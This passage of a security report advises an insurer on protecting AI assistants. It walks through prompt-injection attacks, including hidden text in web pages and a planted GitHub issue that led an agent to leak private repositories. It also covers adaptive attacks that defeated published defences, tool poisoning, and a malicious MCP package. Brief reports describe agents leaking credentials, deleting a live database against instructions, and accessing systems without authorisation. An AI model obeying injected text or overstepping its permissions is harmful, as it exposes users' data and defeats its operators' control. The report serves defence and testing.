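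Attempted attacks are easier to find than victims. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, singles out one case that the research group Unit 42 had found in use. The makers of a scam web page had hidden text in it to persuade AI systems that review advertisements to approve the page. They were trying to influence an automated decision and didn't need to steal any data.

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for prompt injections in an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Researchers searched for well-known phrases, used a model to judge the intent of each passage, and then checked the results by hand. The first step mostly turned up educational material about prompt injection. The rest was largely pranks, attempts to get better treatment in AI summaries, and requests that AI systems stay away. A small number of pages tried to steal data, with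 little skill, and some contained commands to delete the reader's files.

The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many pages that group contained, so the increase could be small in absolute terms. The method would also miss an attack like EchoLeak, which avoided the well-known phrases and arrived in a private mailbox.

Criminals can already buy tools that hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint found underground sellers offering them from about $150 a month. One tool used white text on a white background, which a person can't see but a mail assistant reads normally. Calendar invitations may be the most troublesome for the insurer, because some calendars add an invitation before anyone accepts it, and an assistant asked about tomorrow's meetings would then read it. Proofpoint had not seen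 such attacks on a large scale, and it suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

Some public records make the problem look larger than this. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data*, lists SearchLeak as an incident that caused actual harm and was patched after exploitation. Microsoft's account contradicts this.

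The low number of known victims is weak evidence that the insurer's assistant is safe, because companies with incomplete logs may have missed attacks.

### Filters and training against a persistent attacker

Many companies first try to make the model or a filter recognise prompt injections. They can add instructions telling the model what to trust, train it on examples of injections, or put a classifier in front of it. Developers usually test these defences against a fixed set of known attacks, which doesn't show how well they work against an attacker who rewords an attempt after seeing it fail.

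In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. Some of the defences are designed to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from obtaining harmful answers. In the automated attacks, a program proposed wordings, scored how close each came to success and used the best ones to produce the next batch. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 human attackers. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the products it defeated was Google's.

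The original evaluations of most of the 12 defences had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. The results for the main defences against prompt injection were very different.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
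| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Check text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Checks text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, and Meta SecAlign 2%. Reddy and Gujral suggest that wrapping outside text in labels could have blocked EchoLeak. Spotlighting works in a similar way, and its result makes it doubtful that labels would stop an attacker willing to keep trying.

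The test conditions favoured the attackers. Nasr and colleagues put no practical limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail at all. When attacking the detectors, their program also received the detector's confidence score for each verdict, which a stranger emailing the insurer would not have. The percentages are the share of test scenarios in which a long search found a working attack, so they don't mean that 95 of every 100 malicious emails would succeed. The defences also faced different tests, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

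The defences would still have failed against attackers without the computing power. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants, who had only limited feedback, collectively succeeded in all of them.

A detector is still worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors block unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. But a well-written injection resembles a routine office notice, so a detector strict enough to catch it will also stop genuine mail. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the insurer's 200,000 daily items, staff would have to review 2,000 false alarms a day.

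The newest figures come from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that adds attacks, such as attempts to steal data or deploy ransomware, to realistic office tasks like analysing a bond portfolio. Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with an attack success rate of 2.4%, give or take 2.2 percentage points. The rate was 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% for Grok 4.5. The average for the first 21 models tested was 34.9%.

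PromptArmor sells AI security and advertises its benchmark as having the highest attack success rates against leading models, so it has a reason to choose attacks that work. The tasks are synthetic, and all models ran at medium reasoning effort. The results are also labeled k=5, which usually means five attempts at each case. If a single success among the five counted the case as a success, a 10% rate would mean only about 2% per attempt, assuming the attempts were independent.

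Within those limits, the differences between models are large enough to matter. Attacks succeeded in 33.3% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and in 7.6% against its successor, Astra. Newer models aren't always more resistant, though. The success rate rose from 31.4% for Kimi K3 to 50.0% for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. The insurer should compare models' resistance to these attacks before it chooses one, and again before it accepts an upgrade.

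### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose each malicious email has a 1% chance of working. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 500 of them all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the attacker has about a 99.3% chance of at least one success. One success is enough to steal a file, and sending 500 emails costs almost nothing.

This is why Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks effectively worthless. He is right about an attacker who has chosen the insurer and keeps trying. But the filter would prevent most of the harm from someone who sends the same text to thousands of companies and moves on.

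Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance can be much lower than 99.3% or slightly higher. The 1% might be an average over 100 wordings, one of which always works while the others never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 500 times then has a 1% chance of success, because every email gets the same result. If he instead sends each of the 100 wordings once, he is certain to succeed.

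If the assistant replies to customers, attackers can also learn from each failed attempt what to change. They may not need to practise on the insurer at all. Anyone who buys the same commercial assistant can try thousands of wordings on their own copy, where the insurer will never see the failures, and then send the insurer the one that worked.

The insurer can lower the attacker's odds. If it notices ten strange emails from one sender and blocks the address, the remaining 490 never arrive. A supplier that repairs the flaw makes every later attempt less likely to succeed. The formula is useful mainly as a warning that a low success rate per attempt is little reassurance if nobody is monitoring the attempts.

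### Running the test

The insurer's team should test the routes by which outside text reaches the assistant separately from the routes by which data can leave. In a chain like EchoLeak, if a filter happens to catch the tester's email, the test never reaches the weaknesses behind that filter. The team would report success, but an attacker whose wording got past the filter could still exploit those weaknesses.

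The team sets up a copy of the assistant with dummy claims and a payment tool that moves no money. It then plants a harmless request in each type of content the assistant reads: an email, an attachment, a scanned letter, a calendar invitation and a ticket note. The request might ask the assistant to add an agreed, unusual word to the claim summary. If the word appears there, text from that source can command the assistant. The team should also plant requests for small changes to the answer, such as a different repair date, because a model that ignores an obvious command may still accept a wrong detail.

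A tester can check whether data could leave through the assistant's links and images without using an injection. The tester can ask the assistant to include an image from a server that the insurer controls, then check whether the server received a request. The answer on the screen is poor evidence, because in SearchLeak the data had left before the safeguard changed what the user saw. The tester should repeat this with each link and image format the assistant can produce.

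The team should also check who owns each domain on the list of websites that the assistant's pages may contact, when its registration expires and whether any page there fetches an address supplied by someone else. For a short list this is perhaps a day's work, and it would have caught the weakness that made ForcedLeak possible for $5. Removing a website may break image previews or a link that staff use, so the team should ask them first.

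After these checks, human testers should attack the whole system. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving the testers the details of every defence, because a real attacker may obtain them. Their report should state how many attempts the testers made, how long they had and what feedback they saw. Without that information, "no successful attacks" means very little. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time.

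Reddy and Gujral advise testing again whenever the assistant gains a new data source or feature, and turning each successful attack into a test that runs automatically afterwards. These automatic tests take little effort to run and catch old flaws that return. Testers still need new attacks, for the same reason that a fixed collection of attacks couldn't measure how well the 12 defences worked.

A company that rents an assistant such as Copilot can't repair the assistant's link filter, and it needs the supplier's permission before running test attacks on a shared service. It can still test its own settings, including whether the assistant uses mail from outside the company when answering internal questions.

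### Defences that don't rely on the model's judgement

The surest way to prevent data theft is to remove one of the three conditions. The insurer's assistant has to read both customers' mail and claims, so the easiest condition to remove is usually the route for sending data out. The insurer could stop answers from loading images, remove links to outside websites and allow replies only to the address on the policy. Staff would lose clickable links to repair firms. These changes protect the data even when the attacker's instructions are perfectly worded, provided that the team has found every route out.

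Other assistants can give up a different condition, access to outside email. An assistant that answers questions about personnel rules, for example, doesn't need it. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options to keep such email out of Copilot's answers. With outside email excluded, an answer will be incomplete when the relevant fact is in a supplier's email.

David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a policyholder's email could do only what the policyholder may do, such as open a ticket or look up their own claim. It could not search other customers' files or prepare a payment.

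Another approach is to separate control from data, so that outside text may supply values but may not decide which steps the system takes. A 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced a design of this kind called CaMeL. David C names the paper as one of the first major publications on stopping injection through design.

For the burst pipe claim, such a system could set its steps from the clerk's request before any model reads the email: read the invoice, compare it with the policy, and prepare a payment. A model with no tools would then read the invoice and return only an amount and an account number. Ordinary software would check the account number against the policy file, then pass both values to the payment step. A hidden instruction to email the claims archive to a stranger would have no effect, because no step sends email and the model reading the instruction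 can't add one.

The insurer would have to write and maintain the permitted steps and checks for each kind of task. The design also doesn't protect the values the model returns. A malicious invoice could still cause the model to return the wrong account number, and only the check against the policy file would stop the payment.

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fully fixed the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He warns buyers about products that claim to stop it, and says a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that the problem requires ongoing work.

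Although the model will remain open to persuasion, the whole system doesn't have to be. Insurers employ clerks who can be fooled by fraudulent letters, but they limit how much any one clerk can pay out. David C largely agrees, since he recommends fixed safeguards outside the model as the main protection. The fall from 33.3% to 7.6% between two OpenAI models suggests that models are getting better at resisting, but a lower rate on one company's benchmark is weak evidence of how they would do against an attacker who adapts. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked nearly perfect at first.

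A list of permitted steps works well when the insurer can decide the steps in advance, as with an invoice. It works less well when the email determines what should happen next, for example when a customer asks to change an address, cancel a hire car and add a second claim. The insurer can limit the model to a fixed menu of actions that affect only the sender's own policy, but a deceived model could still choose the wrong action for that customer. The list doesn't help when the task is only writing, such as summarising a disputed claim, so the clerk has to read the original letter before relying on the summary.

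## Limiting what assistants and agents may read and do

An attacker who hides an instruction in a plumber's invoice can at most make the insurer's assistant do what it already has permission to do. The damage depends on which account the assistant uses to open files or prepare payments, and on how much that account can access.

### Whose authority the assistant uses

When the clerk handling the burst-pipe claim asks the assistant for the policyholder's earlier claims, the archive checks an account's access rights before releasing the records. The insurer has to choose whether that account is the clerk's, one that belongs to the assistant alone, or one that the assistant shares with other programs.

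| Account | What a hidden instruction could reach | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's | Everything that clerk may open | The clerk's name, even when the assistant acted |
| The assistant's own | Everything the assistant needs for any clerk's work | The assistant's name, but not who asked |
| A shared account | Everything that any of the programs needs | A name that fits several programs |

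Sharing one account among several programs saves a developer an hour of setup but has little other benefit. If someone copies the archive through that account, the security team can't tell which program was responsible, and cancelling the credential would stop every program that uses it.

Using the clerk's account suits an assistant that answers questions, because the archive applies the same rules as before. But exposure then varies by person, since a finance director's assistant can reach far more than a trainee's. The log also becomes poor evidence. If it shows that a clerk opened her neighbour's claim, she may have asked for it, or the assistant may have retrieved it during a search.

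Giving the assistant its own account suits unattended overnight work. This makes its actions easy to identify, but the archive no longer stops one clerk from seeing another's files through the assistant.

The insurer can combine the two approaches. The assistant gets its own account, every request also names the person it is working for, and the archive releases a file only if both may read it. Suppose the assistant may read all claims but no personnel files, and a clerk may read home claims and her own personnel file. Through the assistant, she can reach only home claims, and the log records both names. However, every connected system has to support this double check. If an old claims system doesn't, the insurer must write the check into the controlling program, where a mistake could expose every claim.

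### The confused deputy

Someone inside the company can also exploit the confused deputy that David C warns about. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote together, gives a hypothetical example. A company gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The employee could not have deleted them directly, but he got the agent to do it with an ordinary request and no hidden text.

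At the insurer, a trainee with no access to fraud investigations might ask the assistant for everything the company knows about a claimant. If the archive checks only the assistant's access rights, it will release any fraud investigation file on the claimant. Checking the trainee's rights as well prevents this.

The double check does not stop an outsider. When a policyholder's email tricks the assistant, both checks still pass because the assistant is working for a clerk who is allowed to read other customers' claims. To protect those claims, the insurer needs the rule that David C passes on, which lowers the assistant's privileges to the sender's while it processes the email.

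The agencies also warn about systems that check permissions only at startup and keep relying on the result. If a clerk moves from claims to marketing at noon, an assistant that checked her rights at nine can still open claims for her in the afternoon.

### How a forgotten permission becomes a search result

An assistant that searches with each user's full rights will find files that someone shared too widely, like the salary spreadsheet that all 2,000 employees could open. Suppose a manager at the insurer gave the whole company access to a plan to close the Leeds office in 2021 so that one consultant could read it, and nobody reversed the change. When an employee in Leeds asks the assistant whether the office is moving, the search program ranks every file her account can open by how well it matches the question and puts the closure plan first.

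This also helps attackers. In an attack chain like EchoLeak, the attacker can steal data from whatever the victim's assistant can reach, so they can get the closure plan by deceiving any of the 2,000 employees, not just a director.

Before launch, the team can create a test account with a new employee's access rights and search for words such as "salary", "redundancy", "passport" and "password". This takes an afternoon and finds only what the testers think to look for. A list of every folder open to the whole company is more complete, but someone has to go through it with the folders' owners. Closing a folder will also lock out a few people who depend on it.

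While this work continues, the insurer can restrict the assistant to folders that someone has checked, starting with the claims manual and the policy wordings. Staff will get less complete answers for some months. If the logs show that an employee's assistant opened files from a department she has never worked with, that suggests a permission still needs correcting.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

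Suppliers can also hold access to a company's data. Companies put Drift, a chat agent made by the sales software company Salesloft, on their websites to talk to visitors, and many connected it to their customer records in Salesforce. Each company approved the connection once, and Drift stored an OAuth access token. OAuth is a standard that lets one program act in another without knowing the user's password.

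Between March and June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which reports the findings of Mandiant's investigation, the attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and then got into Drift's cloud environment, which held customers' tokens. CyberScoop reported that, as of early September, Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

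A Google analyst says in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that an attacker with one stolen token could reach the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift. From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used those tokens and an automated tool to copy records from customers' Salesforce systems. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judge in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the main aim was to find more credentials. The attacker searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud and to Snowflake, a data storage service.

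The network company Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed account of its case. The attacker logged in on 12 August with the Drift integration's credential and listed the types of record in the system. Over the next two days, they counted accounts and users, studied how the support team handled cases, and looked up Salesforce's limits on requests. Nearly 48 hours later, the attacker returned and counted the support cases. On 17 August, they exported the text of those cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the job to hide the export.

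Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days later. Customers had sometimes pasted credentials into their support requests, and the company found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce records were untouched but one email account had been exposed this way. A customer that checked only Salesforce could therefore have missed that its email had been exposed.

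The number of victims is less certain than many accounts suggest. Google told CyberScoop that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations", while Salesforce spoke of a small number of customers. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). Later accounts often drop "potentially". Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), for example, says attackers compromised the systems of more than 700 organisations. The public record doesn't establish 700 victims, but the true number is probably well above 22, since many victims have no reason to announce a theft.

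Multi-factor login did not protect the customers because the attacker never had to log in as an employee. Employees prove who they are with a password and a phone code when they sign in or approve a connection. After that, Salesforce accepted the token itself as proof, whoever sent it. Konthalapally's *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* describes the tokens as bypassing multi-factor login completely.

At least one company stopped attempts to use a stolen Drift token by checking where the connections came from. Okta, which sells identity software, found the attempts against its own Salesforce system. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) says they failed because a rule accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Drift had published the addresses it used, so other customers could have set the same rule. Okta says the setup took significant effort and that many software suppliers don't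 offer the option.

The rule might not have blocked requests sent from inside Drift's cloud environment, where the attacker had been, because they might have come from an approved address. Okta also recommends binding each token to the program that requested it, using a cryptographic key that the program keeps. A copied token is then useless on another machine unless the thief has also taken the key.

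The thief used tokens that Drift held, and needed no prompt injection or mistake by a language model. A token that could only create new sales enquiries would not have let the thief export support cases, and the insurer should ask any chatbot supplier for one that narrow. If the supplier can't provide it, the insurer can have the chatbot send enquiries to a mailbox and let staff enter them by hand. This takes staff a few minutes per enquiry, but the supplier then holds no credentials for the customer records.

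### An email address as proof of identity

Limiting an assistant to the employee's own access rights helps only if the system can establish who the employee is. ServiceNow sells software for internal processes such as IT support, which customers can connect to chatbots in Slack or Microsoft Teams. In October 2025, the security company AppOmni reported a flaw in this connection, CVE-2025-12420, which it named BodySnatcher.

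The ServiceNow flaw began with a shared secret that the chatbot and the platform used to authenticate each other, according to TechInformed. *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (Knowles, 2026) reports that an attacker with no login needed only an employee's email address to impersonate that employee in a conversation. The attacker could then trigger AI agents that acted with the employee's rights, even if the employee was an administrator. In that case, a log that recorded only the account name would have listed the attacker's actions as the administrator's.

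ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. The company updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October, a week after the report. Customers who run the software themselves had to install the update. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, so it is a vulnerability rather than a known incident.

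Impersonation flaws are much older than AI agents, but Aaron Costello, who found the ServiceNow flaw, argues that agents greatly amplify the effect of such flaws (Willing, 2026, *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*). His employer sells protection for this type of software, but the argument is sound. Someone who impersonates an employee to a simple chatbot can do only what its fixed menu allows, whereas an agent may combine several tools in ways its owner never planned.

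### Harm without an attacker

An assistant can also cause damage while doing what an employee asked. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an engineer who told a coding assistant to review software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token in a settings file that also held passwords for live systems and credentials for a personnel system. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service.

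When an AI assistant opens a file, the text goes into the model's context. If the model runs on another company's servers, the text automatically goes there too. Giving such an assistant permission to read a file therefore also gives it permission to send the text to that company.

On one occasion, the assistant was working in a new copy of the project that lacked the file. It retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share, and exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing them. The story comes from NordLayer, which sells network security, and the company involved is unnamed, so outsiders cannot check it. There is no report that anyone misused the passwords. But this sequence requires only a badly organised file and an assistant with permission to open it, neither of which is unusual.

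The insurer's developers could have put each credential in its own file, which would have limited the loss to one token. A safer option is to keep the token in a separate program that contacts the code server for the assistant and returns only the answer. The model never receives the token, so it can't disclose it. But someone has to write and maintain that program, and the assistant can do only what the program supports.

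In NordLayer's second case, an employee's AI assistant could not open the company's internal documentation through its official connection. He asked whether creating a new access token would provide another route, and it did. Blocking one connection was not enough, because the employee could issue himself a token for the same pages.

Deleting data can disrupt a company's daily work more than disclosing it. In July 2025, Amjad Masad, chief executive of the software company Replit, confirmed that its coding agent had deleted data from a customer's live database. The customer had told the agent to make no changes. A model may not follow such an instruction, but an account without permission to delete would have blocked the command. In 2026, AI developers' own agents also accessed outside systems without authorisation.

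### Five categories of risk

On 1 May, six agencies including CISA (2026) released guidance that sorts the risks of agents into five categories. It covers both attacks and accidents.

| Category | What it covers | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Agents with more access than they need; stolen or impersonated agent identities | The claims assistant can also read personnel files |
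| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, outdated permission checks, poor separation between systems | A scheduling add-on gets full access because nobody reviewed it |
| Behaviour | Shortcuts that defeat the purpose of a task, misread requests, deception, manipulation by attackers | An agent told to clear the backlog closes claims that nobody has examined |
| Structural | Errors and attacks that spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a repair date and three others act on it |
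| Accountability | Decisions that nobody can trace or explain | Four agents handled a wrong payment and each log shows only one step |

The categories overlap. The Drift theft, for example, involved stolen identities, which the guidance places under privilege, and a compromised supplier, which it treats as structural. The overlap matters little if the insurer uses the list to check for omissions. The list is less useful for setting priorities, because the guidance illustrates each category with an invented scenario and does not estimate how common each category is.

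The agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Taken literally, this rules out the insurer's assistant, which reads customers' claims and prepares payments. But the same document recommends combining human approval with agreement between several agents for high-stakes actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to go further. An insurer that does so should at least start with reversible tasks. It might have the assistant write summaries for three months before letting it prepare payments.

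### Setting the limits

The insurer's team can start by giving each agent its own account and keys. The team keeps a register of them and rejects any key that isn't on it. No agent may change its own permissions or alter the logs. Extending the separation in the CaMeL design to accounts also helps, with one account for reading emails and the archive and another for preparing payments. The team then has more accounts to maintain, and a fault in the handover between them can delay a claim.

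In the burst pipe case, the controlling program could request a token that opens only this policyholder's records and expires when the task ends. A hidden instruction to fetch another customer's file would fail because the token doesn't cover that file. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise recommends limiting each credential to the exact resources, operations and time that a task needs.

Limiting which data a token can reach usually matters more than limiting how long it lasts. The export from Cloudflare took just over three minutes, so a token that expired after fifteen minutes would not have prevented it. Many systems also issue a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. A thief who steals a refresh token can keep renewing access until someone cancels it. Short lifetimes still help when someone finds a token weeks later in an old log or a copied settings file.

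Limits on amounts and rates reduce the damage from anything that gets past these controls. They have to be enforced by ordinary software that the model can't change. Suppose the insurer caps each payment the assistant prepares at £2,000. A thief could still take £50,000 by having the assistant prepare 25 payments. With a second limit of £5,000 a week to any one bank account, he would need ten accounts to take that much in a week. A third limit, on the daily total paid to accounts the insurer has never paid before, would restrict that too.

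A daily limit on how many files an assistant can read also slows theft. If a clerk deals with 40 claims a day and each involves four files, her assistant needs to read about 160 files a day. With a limit of 500, copying an archive of 300,000 files through her account would take 600 days. After a storm, genuine claims may require more files than the limit allows, so someone with authority to raise it has to be available that evening. An alert at 300 files would give the team time to find out whether the increase comes from genuine claims or theft.

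### When people stop reading the requests

The agencies recommend that a person approve in advance any action that is hard to undo, such as paying a stranger, deleting records or sending a file outside the company. They add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, a hidden instruction could cause the agent to treat a payment as routine and make it without approval.

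Approval works only if the person reads the request. Suppose the insurer's assistant prepares 400 payments a day for ten clerks to approve. Each clerk gets 40 requests, which take 80 minutes at two minutes each. If a manager then also requires approval for every ticket, search and reply, the total might rise to 3,000 requests, and each clerk would need ten hours a day to read their share properly. Clerks will start to approve requests unread, and a dangerous payment will get less attention than it did before the extra checks.

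This problem is worse when bad requests are rare. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, a clerk who reviews 40 a day will see one about every 250 working days, or roughly once a year. It is hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens, especially when the queue is long and every earlier request was fine.

The team can measure whether clerks still read the payments they approve. If the typical approval takes two seconds and clerks have rejected nothing for six months, they probably don't. A better test is to add dummy payments with an altered account number and count how many the clerks stop. If they stop 14 out of 20, they miss about 30% of this kind of fraud, and the insurer should set its payment limits accordingly. The clerks should know that these tests happen, and the dummy payments must not be able to move money.

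Reducing the number of requests staff must review should help more than reminding them to be careful, which is unlikely to work for long. If 380 of the 400 daily payments go to accounts the insurer has already verified for that policy or repair firm, ordinary software can check the match and the payment limits, then release those payments. That leaves 20 payments, or two per clerk. For each one, the screen should show the original invoice and both account numbers, not only the model's summary. With two to review, the clerk also has time to call the policyholder on the number already on file.

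The insurer could have a second model screen the requests first, as the agencies also suggest. That model should receive only the proposed action and the company's rules. If it also reads the email that the first model read, the same hidden instruction may mislead both.

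## Checking connected tools and coding assistants

The insurer can limit what its assistant's account may do, but the assistant does much of its work through tools that other people wrote. A tool for booking repair visits, for example, might come from a stranger who published it last month. Connecting it lets that stranger add text to the model's input and, in many cases, run a program inside the company.

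### How a tool reaches the model

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the assistant that connects to it. Some servers run on the employee's computer, while others run on their publisher's machines and are reached over the internet.

Suppose the insurer connects a server for booking repair visits. The client requests the server's list of tools. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of the inputs, such as a postcode and a date. The client puts these entries into the model's context. When a clerk asks for a plumber on Thursday, the model picks the tool whose description fits and writes a call with the inputs filled in. The client sends the call to the server, which runs the tool's code and returns a result for the model to read.

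The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any call and that the client show them the inputs before sending it, but client makers can ignore both recommendations.

An attacker can abuse a tool's description because the model reads it like any other text. For example, the publisher could write that the model must open a file of passwords before booking a visit. This attack, called tool poisoning, can work even if the model never calls the tool, since the description is already in the context.

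Publishers can also attach safety labels to a tool, such as "read-only". In a March post, the protocol's maintainers warn that a server can use the read-only label and still delete files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients should therefore trust labels only from servers they already trust. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of tools on a random selection of servers had no labels.

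A tool can also change after someone has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. The specification recommends that a server notify clients when its list of tools changes, but a dishonest publisher has no reason to send that notice. If the publisher changes only the code behind a tool, the list stays the same, so the recommendation doesn't apply.

Finally, a tool's result can contain hostile text. This is indirect prompt injection, which the insurer has already tested for in emails and invoices, and it works even when the tool's publisher is honest.

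### The GitHub demonstration

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this last kind of attack on GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an assistant work with the code repositories in a user's GitHub account (*GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025).

The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can report a problem with a public repository by opening an issue, so the researchers opened one containing instructions for an AI agent. They then asked Claude 4 Opus, a new model at the time, to look at the open issues. The model read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of the private projects and the demo user's salary and plan to move to South America.

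GitHub could not fix this in its server, because the server had worked as designed. The agent could reach the private repositories because it was using the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. A single connection therefore met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

Claude Desktop, the program used in the test, asks users to approve each call by default. But Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

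Invariant Labs proposes a rule that restricts an agent to one repository per session, and sells software that can enforce it. A company can get much the same protection by giving the agent a token that covers only one repository. Developers then have to change tokens when a task involves two repositories. A malicious issue could still make the agent damage the repository it is allowed to use.

### The fake Postmark package

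Companies use Postmark to send email from their own software. In 2025 someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. It let an assistant send email through Postmark. Postmark had its own MCP server but had not published it on npm. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, the publisher had copied Postmark's code.

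The first 15 versions of the Postmark-MCP package worked properly. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the publisher controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also traces the change to that version. Recipients could not see the copy, and the model could not detect it because the tool sent each email as requested. A prompt injection filter would not have helped because the attack did not use prompt injection.

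Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT gives a total of about 1,643 downloads, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 every week. One company can also download a package many times. Koi calls its figures a guess, and the true number of victims could be far lower.

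The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies already on customers' computers kept working. Those customers had to uninstall the package, replace any passwords they had sent by email, and search their mail logs for the unfamiliar address. A company that had pinned the package to version 1.0.15 would have lost nothing.

Imitation packages continue to appear. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes one from June 2026 whose name resembled that of the official MCP server for Postgres, a common database. Its code ran during installation and sent out the computer's name. Asking staff to approve each tool call does not protect against such a package, because the code runs before the assistant calls any tool.

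### How many published servers have flaws

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is the most complete recent study of published MCP servers. Kraishan recorded all 21,643 servers listed in the official public registry in August 2026, obtained code for 14,353 of them, and scanned it for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness, such as a disabled login. The scanner flagged 15.2% of the servers for at least one problem and 11.1% for a serious one.

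Such patterns also match harmless code, so Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand. Of 42 findings about servers open to the network without a login, 30 (71%) were real, which lowers the estimate for this weakness from 9.6% of servers to 6.8%. The scanner was wrong far more often about places where outside text could become a command. Only 7 of 42 such findings were real, which lowers that estimate from 1.06% to 0.18%. With these corrections, about 7.6% of the scanned servers have a serious weakness. This figure is an estimate because one person did all the checking by reading code, without running any of the servers.

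It also describes what people publish, which may differ from what companies use. Only 48.8% of the 400 randomly selected registry servers completed the opening exchange with a client, so many entries are probably abandoned. Other servers never appear in the registry. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a study of advertising in tool results, counted more than 330,000 remote servers by searching many sources.

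A larger code scan produced a much lower rate because it counted only flaws confirmed with a working attack. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, affecting at most 0.3% of the repositories. It covered three types of coding error and left out missing logins, which account for most of Kraishan's total.

Tests of live servers found serious errors too. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers over the internet and identified 68 reportable vulnerabilities. The study also found that 91.8% of the servers did not use OAuth, but some of these may not need it because they use another type of login or offer only public information.

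Poisoned descriptions seem to be rare in the registry. Kraishan's scanner found none, although it would miss disguised wording. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an earlier study that reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 servers. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and the two studies probably counted different things.

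Servers often change after publication. Among 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases, the server's internet address moved to a different host. Most of these moves were surely routine, as Kraishan accepts, but a client can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't store tool descriptions, so a company that wants to detect changes to them has to keep its own copies.

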